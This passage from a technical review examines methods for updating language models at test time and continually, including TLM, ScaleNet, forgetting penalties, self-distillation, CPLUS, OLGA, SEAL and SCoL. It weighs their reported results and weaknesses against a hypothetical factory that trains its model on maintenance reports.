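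They assembled ten datasets of 5,000 examples each, covering specialist subjects, general instructions and reasoning. They scored answers in the first two groups with ROUGE-Lsum, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored on the specialist subjects. In the main version, the model trained on all the questions before answering any. In the online version, it answered questions as they arrived and updated once every 100 questions.

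| Subject | Original model | Trained on all questions first | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

Hu and colleagues report that the main version improved scores on specialist subjects by 20% or more, which is true of most of their comparisons but not all. Llama2-13B improved by 16% on finance, as did Qwen2.5-7B on geography. On general instructions, the 8-billion-parameter model gained between 3% and 14%. For comparison, they also adapted Tent's method, which lowers the entropy of the model's own output, to language models. It cut the geography score from 0.245 to 0.078.

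The online version more closely resembles a stream, but its results are much weaker. It kept less than a tenth of the main version's gain in medicine and about a seventh in finance, although it did better in agriculture. This may be partly because it had too little training, with only fifty updates compared with thousands in the main version. Still, the main results come from a setting where every question is available in advance.

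It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from better knowledge. A model can raise its ROUGE score by matching the length and phrasing of the reference answers. In agriculture, the 8-billion-parameter model's ROUGE score rose by 58%, but its BERTScore, which compares meaning using another model's representations of the words, fell slightly from 0.667 to 0.653. A third measure, BLEURT, improved. I would not conclude from these results that the model had learned much about agriculture.

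Selecting questions by perplexity barely changed the geography score, which was 0.321 with selection and 0.319 without it. Selection avoided only 5% of the training steps, but it avoided 70% in the online version, so its main value may be in saving computation. High perplexity can mean that a text is new and informative, but a random serial number also has high perplexity. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) tested several recent architectures and found that updating by gradient steps helped prediction very unevenly. In a follow-up test on one model, weighting the steps by surprise helped less than using a constant rate.

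### Does a better-predicted question get a better answer?

TLM depends on a link between the question x and the right answer y. Let g_x be the direction in which the weights should move to make the question more probable, and g_y the direction that makes the right answer more probable once the model has read the question. After a small step of size η along g_x,

log p_new(y | x) ≈ log p_old(y | x) + η(g_x · g_y).

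The product g_x · g_y is positive when the two directions broadly agree. Suppose a model has only two weights and g_x is (3, 1). If g_y is (1, −1), the product is 2, and a step of size 0.01 raises the log-probability of the right answer by about 0.02. If g_y is (−1, 2), the product is −1, and the same step lowers that log-probability by about 0.01.

Hu and colleagues found that the product was non-negative in 395 of 400 batches (98.75%), each containing 50 questions with their answers. This is good evidence that the directions usually agree on average for questions from these specialist subjects. It's weaker evidence about individual questions, which TLM trains on one at a time, because averaging over 50 can hide many disagreements. The formula also holds only for small steps. A positive product guarantees only that the right answer becomes more probable, so a wrong answer could still gain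 more and overtake it.

Training could make a model better at predicting questions but worse at answering them. The probability of an answer y given a question x is p(y | x) = p(x, y)/p(x). If training makes a question 16 times as probable, but the question together with its right answer only 8 times as probable, the probability of the right answer given the question halves. Suppose most of the factory's questions have the form "Did pump seven fail on Monday?" and the right answer is usually no. Training on the questions teaches the model that "fail" tends to follow the name of a pump, which could push it towards answering yes.

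The link should also be weak when the answer depends on a fact that the question doesn't contain, or on a long chain of reasoning that looks nothing like the question. TLM did improve GSM8K accuracy from 76.1% to 80.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 77.6% to 91.0% for a smaller one. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) retested TLM on six newer models and seven mathematics benchmarks, and found much smaller gains. Average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.7 points, but some of these benchmarks are so small that one extra correct answer adds more than 3 points to the score. On the much larger GSM8K, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.8 points for all four Qwen models and rose by 0.5 to 0.6 points for the other two.

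Song and colleagues tested TLM as a rival to their own method, so they had little reason to tune it carefully. Even so, they explain convincingly that predicting the words of a mathematics problem has little to do with solving it. The factory needs an even stronger link between predicting text and answering questions than TLM does, because its model trains on reports and the questions come months later in a different form.

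### How large an update should be

Even if the directions agree, too large a step can ruin the model. Xu, Chen and Yin (2026) studied this problem in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*. They trained an adapter for up to five gradient steps on a single prompt, generated the answer, and discarded the adapter before the next prompt.

The method adds ScaleNet, a small network that sets the size of each update step separately for each of the two matrices the adapter modifies in each layer. If φ is the part of the adapter that modifies one of these matrices, step k changes φ by −ηsₖ∇L, where L is the loss on the prompt and sₖ is ScaleNet's multiplier for that matrix and step. ScaleNet's input is a summary of the language model's representation of the prompt, along with the step number and the planned number of steps.

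To train ScaleNet, Xu and colleagues let the model adapt to a prompt, measured its loss on the correct answer, and adjusted the multipliers to reduce that loss. They ignored each multiplier's effect on later gradients, which would have required a lot of computation to calculate. The table shows results for Llama3.3-70B-Instruct on the datasets that Hu and colleagues assembled, with loss in nats per token of the correct answer.

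| Steps | Loss, fixed rate | ROUGE-Lsum, fixed rate | Loss, ScaleNet | ROUGE-Lsum, ScaleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.21 | 0.233 | 2.21 | 0.233 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 0.233 | 1.66 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 11.50 | 0.003 | 1.70 | 0.273 |

With the fixed rate, the first step helped very slightly, but the second raised the loss to 5.85. The same rate barely affected Qwen3-32B, whose loss went from 2.18 to 2.17 after five steps. A learning rate that is safe for one model can therefore badly damage another. The comparison somewhat overstates ScaleNet's advantage, because a lower fixed rate would presumably have done less damage to the larger model. A fairer comparison is with a version of ScaleNet that learned one multiplier per step for all layers. Its best loss was 2.14, so most of the improvement came from treating the layers differently. ScaleNet's multipliers varied sharply between neighbouring layers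 and were largest on average at the first step.

The ScaleNet columns also show that the version with the lowest loss may not write the answers that best match the correct ones. Loss was lowest after one step, when ROUGE-Lsum was below its starting value. After five steps, loss was slightly higher but ROUGE-Lsum was much better. This loss was measured on the correct answers, and a loss on unlabeled text is an even less direct measure of answer quality.

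ScaleNet helped most when the prompt contained the information needed for the answer. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a supplied passage, five steps raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.772 to 0.831. On open questions without a passage, the same model improved from 0.132 to 0.171, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model dropped from 0.277 to 0.251.

The word "unsupervised" in the paper's title applies only to using ScaleNet. Training it required about 30,000 examples with correct answers for each combination of model and dataset, and Xu and colleagues say that it may not transfer well to very different tasks. The factory has far fewer old questions than that. It could instead train several copies of the model at different learning rates and, when each new report arrives, keep the copy that predicts it best before training on it. This method requires no answers and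 would detect a learning rate as destructive as the one in the table. However, it would favour the rate that best predicts the next report, which may be too low for the model to store a fact that appears only once.

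## Penalising the loss of earlier material

Training a model on today's report can damage what it learned from yesterday's, because both depend on the same weights. Researchers call severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it in a model with 2 million parameters, trained on four tasks with three-digit numbers, one after another: adding, reversing the digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000. As the model learned each task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. Forgetting also happens within long documents. On documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues found that perplexity ended at about 12.3 when they updated an adapter on one segment after another, compared with about 3.5 when they trained it on the whole document at once.

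The likelihood gain on a new report doesn't measure the loss of earlier material. A step that helps the new report can hurt an old one, just as a step that makes a question more probable can make its right answer less probable. In the earlier example with two weights, suppose the direction (3, 1) helps the new report and (−1, 2) helps an old one. After a step of size 0.01 along the first direction, the log-likelihood of the new report rises by 0.10 nats and that of the old one falls by 0.01. The likelihood gain would still be 0.10 if the old report had lost ten times as much.

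### Combining acquisition and forgetting

The obvious remedy is to score the old reports too. Wang and colleagues use the reward

r = u − λf,

where u is acquisition (here, the likelihood gain on the current text), f is forgetting, and λ sets how heavily forgetting counts. With λ = 0 the reward is the plain likelihood gain, while a very large λ favours updates that change almost nothing.

The simplest choice for f is the average drop in log-likelihood over the past texts. Wang and colleagues instead calculate it in four steps:

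1. For each past text x, take the drop log p_old(x) − log p_new(x), where p_old is the model just before this update.
2. Divide the drop by |log p_old(x)|, which gives the fraction lost.
3. Average these fractions over all past texts.
4. Multiply by the average of |log p_old(x)| over the same texts, which turns the result back into nats.

The last step puts f on the same scale as u. It multiplies the penalty of every candidate update by the same number, so it doesn't change which candidate has the lowest penalty.

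Suppose there are two past texts, A at −1,000 nats and B at −4,000, and two updates with equal acquisition.

| | Drop on A | Drop on B | Average drop | Fraction of A | Fraction of B | Normalised penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | 50 | 80 | 65 | 5% | 2% | 87.5 |
| Update 2 | 20 | 120 | 70 | 2% | 3% | 62.5 |

For update 1, the average fraction is 3.5%, so the normalised penalty is 3.5% of the average size of 2,500 nats, or 87.5 nats. If both updates gain 300 nats on the new text and λ is 1, update 1 has the higher reward with the average drop (235 against 230), but update 2 has the higher reward with the normalised penalty (237.5 against 212.5). The rankings differ because normalisation makes a nat lost from A count four times as much as a nat lost from B.

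### Which version to use

The right choice depends on why B has the lower log-likelihood. If the reason is that B is four times as long, normalisation treats the two reports as equally important. That makes sense if the engineer will ask one question about each, but the average drop is better if longer reports attract proportionally more questions.

But B may also be the same length as A and harder to predict. Normalisation then discounts B for being unfamiliar, even though an unfamiliar report may contain the most new facts. It may also contain the most serial numbers, and neither version of the penalty distinguishes these from new facts. In Wang and colleagues' long-document experiment, every segment was 2,048 tokens long, so normalisation corrected only for predictability. For reports of different lengths, dividing each drop by the number of tokens would correct for length without discounting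 unfamiliar reports.

Normalising gives more influence to passages the model already predicts well, because it divides their drops by a small number. Wang and colleagues intend the opposite, since they expect raw drops to give these passages too much influence. Suppose the model has nearly memorised one old report, which scores −50 nats, while another scores −4,000. An update that lowers the first report's score by 20 nats and leaves the second unchanged has an average drop of 10 but a normalised penalty of 405. Training would then avoid lowering the memorised report's score, even at the expense of large gains elsewhere.

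Both versions also penalise the loss of any material from the old reports, even wording that a later report has corrected.

Another difficulty is that f is an average, so its influence doesn't grow with the number of earlier reports. Suppose an update gains 300 nats on today's report and loses 100 nats on each of 90 earlier ones. With λ = 1, the reward is 200, although the model has lost 9,000 nats across the earlier reports. Setting λ to the number of earlier reports would count every nat equally, but it could also stop the model from learning much late in the stream. Wang and colleagues suggest adapting λ to the length of the context.

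The penalty can also miss slow losses, because p_old is always the latest model. If every update makes an old report's log-likelihood 1% worse, a report that starts at −1,000 nats reaches about −2,450 after 90 updates. No single update lowers it by more than about 25 nats, which a gain of 300 outweighs. The factory could save each report's log-likelihood just after the model learns the report, but this would help only with a limit on how far the log-likelihood may then fall, because subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't change which candidate has the highest reward. If the limit were 10% worse than the saved value, it would block the tenth such update.

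Adding the penalty improved retention in an experiment that measured forgetting by accuracy on old questions. The long-document experiment, however, has no comparison that isolates the effect of the likelihood version of the penalty.

### Self-distillation

A penalty only affects which of the available updates is chosen, and if they all damage the old reports, the least harmful one is chosen. Other methods change the update itself. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is a version of the same model.

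Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before training it on new material. The copy writes text starting from nothing but a marker for the beginning of a document. Training then penalises the student when its predictions on this text move away from the copy's. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

log p_old(x) − log p_new(x)

over texts x written by the old model. This is the unnormalised forgetting term with self-written texts in place of stored reports. Unlike the average over a few stored reports, it can never be negative, so getting better at one kind of text cannot fully cancel getting worse at another.

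When its training included text it had generated itself, the small model learned all four number tasks without forgetting any. Marek and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Ordinary training lowered its average score on three knowledge benchmarks, and the KL penalty almost eliminated this drop. A LoRA adapter was not enough by itself, since in a model with 205 million parameters it learned less mathematics than full training and forgot more.

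The method stops working when the model has no spare capacity. A model with 6 million parameters, already trained on 100 billion tokens, could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. For the factory, coverage is probably the bigger problem. Each number task made up a large share of what the small model could write, but a large model writing freely would hardly ever mention pump seven. The penalty could preserve general knowledge while the model forgot the repair to pump seven. The factory could prompt the copy with the headings of old reports, but the copy might invent the contents, which the penalty would then preserve.

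*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) uses a teacher to change how the model learns the new material. The teacher receives a question and either a worked answer or a relevant text, while the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. This is equivalent to rewarding an answer y to a question x by log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x), where c is the worked answer or text given to the teacher.

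The teacher is meant to solve the task while still writing much as the original model does. On a tool-use task, the model solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. The teacher's outputs differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

Shenfeld and colleagues then trained a model on Wikipedia articles about disasters in 2025. Self-distillation reached 89% accuracy, compared with 80% for fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% for training on the articles alone. Self-distillation also taught a model three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and it depends on the model's ability to use its prompt. On science questions, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation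 than with ordinary fine-tuning, while one with 14 billion did 7 points better.

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) got much less favourable results on tool use when they compared the method with their own in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

| Model | Training | Tool use | Average on five older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 52.6% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 64.0% |
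| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-distillation | 35.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 55.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 63.9% | 59.1% |

The Llama model kept its old abilities perfectly but got worse at the task it was supposed to learn. A retention score therefore means little without an acquisition score. The Qwen model learned the task but forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning, mainly because it became much worse at following formatting instructions. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that the original method moves the student too far by treating the teacher's probabilities as the complete target, and proposes moving it only part of the way towards them.

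There is also a theoretical argument that self-distillation should cause less forgetting. *Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) models reasoning as a path through a graph. In this model, a hint containing only the important steps changes only the weights for those steps, while ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights for every step on the path, including routine ones that earlier tasks also use. The proof assumes that related tasks never need different important steps from the same point. Reports that give different accounts of the same pump could easily violate this assumption.

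### Blocking the harmful part of an update

*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) introduces CPLUS, which starts from a few retained examples of old behaviour, called anchors. A frozen copy of the model reads two anchors at a time, writes new questions of the same kind and answers them, producing 512 "self-probes". At the start of each pass through the new data, CPLUS computes the gradient of the loss on the anchors and on the self-probes, and averages the two. It then checks every proposed weight change against this average and blocks those that would raise the loss on the old behaviour. It also smooths these decisions over successive steps, so most changes end up partly blocked.

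In the example with two weights, the proposed step is (0.03, 0.01). The old report loses 0.03 nats from the first change and gains 0.02 from the second. Without smoothing, CPLUS would cancel the first change and keep the second, so the old report would gain 0.02 nats instead of losing 0.01. The new report would gain only 0.01 nats instead of 0.10, so this protection can slow learning considerably.

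The model is never trained on the probes, so a wrong probe can block a useful change, but the model can't learn the error from it. In matched tests, Cho and colleagues found that using the probes this way preserved more of the earlier material than training on them.

The experiments covered five models with up to 4 billion parameters and four multiple-choice benchmarks. Retention was the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct. CPLUS had the highest retention in 118 of 120 settings, and with only four or eight anchors it led by an average of 7.7 points on the Qwen3 models. In one run with eight anchors, the anchors alone preserved 55% of the correct answers, the probes alone 71%, and the full method 80%. When a model learned all four benchmarks in sequence, its final average accuracy was 78.9%, against 69.7% for the best alternative. With few anchors, however, the method prevented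 only 47% of the forgetting in the smallest Qwen3 model and 69% in the largest.

Cho and colleagues also show that, before smoothing, a small step can damage the old material by at most the step size times the error in the averaged gradient. Large steps are therefore risky when the anchors are unrepresentative. In a single run with ten times the usual learning rate, retention was only 39%, though ordinary fine-tuning retained just 22%.

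All these experiments used questions with known answers, both as new data and as anchors. The calculation needs only gradients, so it should also work with the prediction loss on reports, but this is untested. The probes would then be imitation maintenance reports, which might protect the model's knowledge of the factory's vocabulary and style. The method would protect its knowledge of a particular repair only if an anchor or a probe happened to contain that repair.

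### Compressing the old texts

Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training*, replace the old texts with a few synthetic ones. Their method, OLGA, searches for short texts whose training gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of a whole batch of real texts. Training on the synthetic texts should change the weights in roughly the same way as training on the real ones.

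OLGA needs no labels, but the texts must be sorted into groups, either by existing records or by automatic clustering. For each group, it finds the 100 tokens to which the model gives a much higher probability in that group than elsewhere, and uses their average probabilities as the training target. When a new batch arrives, OLGA compresses it to five texts per group, combines these with the five already in memory, and compresses the result to five again, so the memory never grows.

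The tests used a model with 1.3 billion parameters on five tasks with two classes each, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Over a stream of batches, OLGA's average accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 67.0% for the best method of choosing five real examples and 87.3% for keeping everything. When Pakdamansavoji and colleagues compressed a single batch, OLGA's lead was 10.2 points with five texts per group but only 1.7 with ten. They also used accuracy on labelled examples to pick the best checkpoint in each run. Two measurements of the memory that take little compute did not predict how well a model trained on it would perform, so a user without labels would have little way to judge whether a memory is good.

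One synthetic text for negative film reviews describes a teacher giving a long and boring lecture. It conveys dissatisfaction, which is all the task requires, but nothing about any particular film. In the factory, a memory made of such texts might preserve the difference between pump reports and boiler reports, but it probably wouldn't record which pump failed.

### What has to be kept

| Method | What the factory must keep | What it would mainly protect |
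|---|---|---|
| Forgetting penalty | Old reports, or a sample of them | The text of the reports it keeps |
| KL penalty on self-written text | A frozen copy of the model | General abilities |
| Self-distillation with demonstrations | A slowly updated copy of the model, and demonstrations or texts for the new material | General abilities and earlier skills |
| CPLUS | 4 to 128 old examples, 512 probes, one stored gradient and one mask | Behaviour similar to the examples |
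| OLGA | Five synthetic texts per group and the original model | Broad differences between groups |

The copies of the model need little extra storage if the factory trains only an adapter. CPLUS's gradient and mask each contain one number per trained weight, so together they would take about 16 gigabytes at ordinary precision if all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model were updated. Wang and colleagues keep old texts only while training the model to choose its updates. They keep none once the model is in use, but nothing then checks whether a particular update has caused forgetting.

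If the factory keeps only the latest model, it can try to preserve that model's present behaviour, but it can't recover what earlier updates erased. It can't even tell what is missing, because it has nothing to compare the model with. It also can't distinguish a fact the model learned from a mistake the model made, so it will protect both. A repair mentioned once is especially likely to be lost, because the model may never write about it unprompted.

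Ninety reports of 2,048 tokens each take up less than a megabyte, so disk space is not a good reason to delete them. Privacy may be a good reason, but Wang and colleagues warn that sensitive information can be harder to remove once it is in the weights. If the factory deletes the reports, it could therefore lose the ability to check its repair records while private details remain in the model, where they are hard to erase.

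## Training a model to choose its own updates

In the examples so far, a person chose how the factory's model would train on each report, including what text to train on, which layers to change and how large the update steps should be. The best choices may well differ between a list of spare parts and an account of a boiler accident. Several recent methods let the model make some of these choices and use reinforcement learning to improve them.

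### Writing the training text

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write the text it would learn from. Their method, SEAL, has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, called a self-edit. The researchers train an adapter on the passage and the self-edit, then ask the updated model questions about the passage without showing it again. In the outer loop, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers train and test an adapter three times for each self-edit, keep the self-edit for each passage that led to the best answers, and train the model to write more like it. One round takes 750 adapter trainings, or about six hours on two H100 processors.

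After two rounds, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters answered 47.0% of the questions about single SQuAD passages.

| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and statements from the model before outer training | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and statements from SEAL | 47.0% |

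Training on the passage itself barely improved the answers (second row), which is discouraging for a factory that trains on raw reports. The wording of the prompt also mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, its accuracy was 49.4% before any reinforcement learning and 55.6% after two rounds. Across the five prompts tested, two rounds added between 2.5 and 11.4 points.

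Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let a model write these requests itself and choose settings such as the learning rate. The model's best result was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the human-written request to rewrite the passage. One early attempt scored 4.4% because the learning rate it chose was too high. Within a few rounds, the five requests the model proposed each time had become almost identical.

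SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage, and Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps it from learning on unlabeled text. They suggest that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage, which would give the factory a noisy score where it now has none. SEAL does nothing to prevent forgetting either, and its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined over eight self-edits in a row.

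### Choosing which layers to change

Self-Consolidating Language Models, or SCoL, is the method that Wang and colleagues developed from SEAL. Here the training text is fixed, and the model chooses which of its layers will receive an adapter. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose 28 layers allow about 13 million different choices of ten. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Show the model a context, ask it for up to ten layer numbers, and sample ten answers.
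2. For each answer, attach an adapter to the named layers and train it on the context. The learning rate and the number of passes are always the same.
3. Score each of the ten updated models by what it acquired minus λ times what it forgot.
4. Merge the best adapter into the model, discard the other nine, and continue to the next context with the changed model.
5. Compare the ten answers in pairs and record which had the higher reward, leaving out near ties.
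6. At the end of the stream, return to the model from the start of the round and train it to prefer the winning answers. The next round begins with this model.

Here are invented results for three of the ten answers for a maintenance report, in nats with λ = 1.

| Layers named | Likelihood gain | Forgetting | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 27 | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| 4, 11, 20 and 27 | 220 | 20 | 200 |
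| 0 to 9 | 310 | 150 | 160 |

The factory would merge the first adapter, although the third predicts the report slightly better. The three answers also give three preference pairs, and ten would give up to 45.

Step 6 discards everything the model learned from the training stream except how to choose layers, because the aim is a model that chooses well from the beginning of any new stream. The training method, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), is designed to raise the odds of the winning answer relative to the losing one by a fixed factor and no further. That factor is about 2.7 with the settings Wang and colleagues used. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the target is 73% for the winner and 27% for the loser. Wang and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate only the best answers, as SEAL does. In the worst case, the model then produced only 14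 different lists for 100 passages, and one list made up 61% of its answers.

The design has two weaknesses. Its stated objective is the total reward over the whole stream, but each comparison uses only the immediate reward, so it doesn't penalize an update that makes later reports harder to learn. The preferences also come from a model that has already merged earlier updates, but they are used to train a model that has had none of them. After 40 merged updates, the best layers may no longer be the same. Zweiger and colleagues collected rewards only from the current model because they were concerned that older rewards would be out of date.

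Training SCoL takes a lot of computation. A round of 50 passages requires 500 adapters, and each updated model is tested on every earlier passage, for a total of 12,250 passage tests. The updates must also run in order, because each one changes the model that chooses the next. Each round took Wang and colleagues about 4.3 hours. After training, the model outputs one list for each context and applies it without trying alternatives or computing a reward.

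### A test with known answers

Wang and colleagues first tested SCoL on a stream of 100 SQuAD passages with about five questions each. They trained the adapters on each passage and on statements that a SEAL-trained model had written in advance. The reward measured acquisition as the share of the current passage's questions answered correctly, and forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on earlier passages. A separate copy of the original model graded the answers.

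Immediate accuracy is the model's accuracy on each passage right after that passage's update. Retention is the average accuracy on the first 99 passages after all 100 updates. The table gives standard errors where they are available.

| Method | Immediate accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never updated | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, one passage after another | 13.7% ± 1.7 | 1.3% ± 1.2 |
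| Last ten layers every time | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| SCoL without the forgetting term | 34.3% ± 2.0 | 14.6% ± 1.6 |
| SCoL | 35.4% ± 0.8 | 20.5% ± 1.3 |

The forgetting term raised retention by 5.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.1, so the gain is probably real. The 1.1-point difference in immediate accuracy could easily be due to chance. The standard errors come from three repeats of the adapter training, so they don't cover variation between runs of the outer training, which could produce a better or worse chooser by luck.

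In the first row of the table, which matters most to the engineer, SCoL correctly answered 20.5% of the questions about earlier passages after 100 updates, while the original model answered 28.2% without having trained on any of those passages. SCoL greatly reduced the damage from sequential training, but its updates helped only while a passage was recent, and someone who asked all the questions at the end would have done better with the original model.

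Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between learning and retention in *Beyond Update Counts*, which set separate pass marks for immediate learning, later recall and preservation of unrelated behaviour. All six of the LoRA settings they selected for editing facts passed the first test, and none passed the other two. Wang and colleagues did not test unrelated behaviour, so SCoL may also have damaged abilities unrelated to the passages.

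### Whether the choice of layers matters

Always updating the last ten layers gave a retention of 20.1%, 0.4 points below SCoL. Sequential SEAL, which doesn't select layers, retained 1.3%. A fixed rule that needs no reward therefore achieves nearly all of SCoL's retention advantage over SEAL. SCoL's immediate accuracy was 6.6 points higher than the fixed rule's, so the outer training seems to have found layers that learn a new passage better, rather than layers that forget less.

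An obvious comparison, with ten layers picked at random, is missing. *Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in a different setting. It trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and then tested the model's common sense, which the training did not cover.

| Layers with adapters | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.6% | 33.4% |
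| All | 51.8% | 25.8% |
| Random selection | 51.4% | 27.1% |
| Selected by similarity | 52.2% | 31.8% |

The two selections had the same number of layers. Using fewer layers recovered 1.3 of the 7.6 points that ordinary training lost, and choosing them well recovered another 4.7. Pang and colleagues chose the layers that change the direction of their input the most. They calculated the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output, which is 1 if the direction stays the same, and put adapters only on layers where it was below 0.85. The calculation needs no labels and took 2.8 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters. The factory could run it on its reports, though nobody has tested it on a long series of updates.

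Results from other studies are mixed. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) found that, with adapters in 12 of 36 layers, a calibrated selection of layers had 25% lower perplexity than a random one. But in *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026), random selection reached 40.7% accuracy and guided selection 39.8%, a difference well within the noise. Zhao and colleagues varied how often four groups of layers in one model were updated, keeping the total number of updates the same, and accuracy on a retrieval task ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%. Placement can clearly matter, but it is hard to guess from these studies how ten random layers would have compared with SCoL's choice.

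Wang and colleagues use each layer's Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the loss, as evidence that SCoL chooses sensibly. Small changes to a layer with high Fisher information have a large effect on how well the model predicts the text. Of the layers SCoL chose, 45.1% were among the most sensitive for the new passage, compared with 35.7% for random choices. But a model that always chose the same late layers could get a similar result if those layers were usually sensitive. The measurement also used only the new passage, so it doesn't identify the layers that earlier passages depend on.

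### The loss of variety

After two rounds of outer training, SCoL produced 82 different lists of layers for the 100 passages. Wang and colleagues then ran two more rounds.

| | Different lists, rounds 2, 3 and 4 | Immediate accuracy, rounds 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SCoL | 82, 39, 5 | 35.4%, 33.5%, 36.5% |
| SCoL without the forgetting term | 85, 69, 33 | 34.3%, 37.5%, 39.1% |

(The original table of these results appears to have its row labels swapped. The assignment here follows the paper's text and its other table for round 2.)

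Wang and colleagues regard the loss of variety as a failure and recommend stopping early, at round 2. They also attribute SCoL's advantage over the last ten layers to choosing different layers for different passages. The later rounds make this explanation doubtful, because a model that used only five lists learned new passages just as well as one that used 82. A few good lists may be enough for almost any passage. Using SCoL's most common list for the whole stream would be one way to test this. If it did as well, the factory could find one good list in advance and would not need a model to choose. Retention figures for the later rounds are missing, however, and variety may help the model retain what it learned.

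Variety also does not guarantee good updates. In another version, the model could choose the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately. In round 3 it still produced 99 different lists, but immediate accuracy fell from 35.1% to 6.7%. Choosing individual weight matrices also worked worse than choosing whole layers, apparently because a model of this size struggles to write a valid list of 70 or 100 items.

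### A test without labels

The second experiment used likelihoods for the reward. Wang and colleagues took long documents from LongBench v2, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions. They trained SCoL on ten documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and tested it on 40 others of that length and 20 of up to 64,000 tokens. Each document was a separate stream. At the end of each stream, the model sampled ten answers to the document's question, and its score was the share that were correct.

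| Method | 40 shorter documents | 20 longer documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no document | 32.5% ± 0.4 | 29.5% ± 0.5 |
| Whole document in the prompt | 38.0% ± 0.5 | 35.5% ± 0.8 |
| Summary by Kimi-K2.6 in the prompt | 39.3% ± 0.5 | 36.0% ± 0.7 |
| Training on the whole document at once | 39.5% ± 0.5 | 41.5% ± 0.5 |
| Training on one segment after another | 36.5% ± 0.8 | 23.0% ± 1.0 |
| SCoL | 42.3% ± 0.8 | 37.0% ± 1.0 |

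SCoL scored higher than the same model with the whole document in its prompt, even though SCoL never had the whole document available. On the longer documents, it scored 14 points higher than plain sequential training, which scored below the original model and slightly below chance. SCoL also handled streams up to twice as long as those it was trained on.

The reported standard errors of about 1 point make these results look more precise than they are, presumably because they describe only repeated sampling on the same documents. If all the questions were equally hard, a score of 37% on 200 answers, ten for each of twenty documents, would have a standard error of 3.4 points as an estimate for documents of this kind. If the model always gave the same answer to the same question, the ten answers would count as one and the standard error would be 10.8 points. The true standard error is somewhere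 between these two figures. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable because every method was tested on the same questions. The leads of 1.5 and 4.3 points over putting the whole document in the prompt could still be chance, but the lead of 14 points over sequential training is more convincing.

That lead still doesn't show that the intrinsic reward worked. Plain sequential training put adapters in all 28 layers, while SCoL used at most ten. In the SQuAD experiment, restricting updates to the last ten layers accounted for almost all of the retention. The same restriction might explain the whole difference here. The long-document experiment can't rule this out, because it has no comparison with fixed layers, random layers or the model's choices before outer training, and no version without the forgetting term. All of these comparisons would be feasible, since Wang and colleagues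 report that evaluating all 60 documents took about six hours.

The acquisition part of the reward can also favour memorised wording, because the adapter trains on each segment ten times before being scored on it. Every candidate trains for the same length, so layers that memorise easily have an advantage. The adapters trained on pieces of only 128 tokens. If a report names a pump on its first page and the repair on its third, the two would never appear in the same piece, so the adapter would have little chance to learn the connection.

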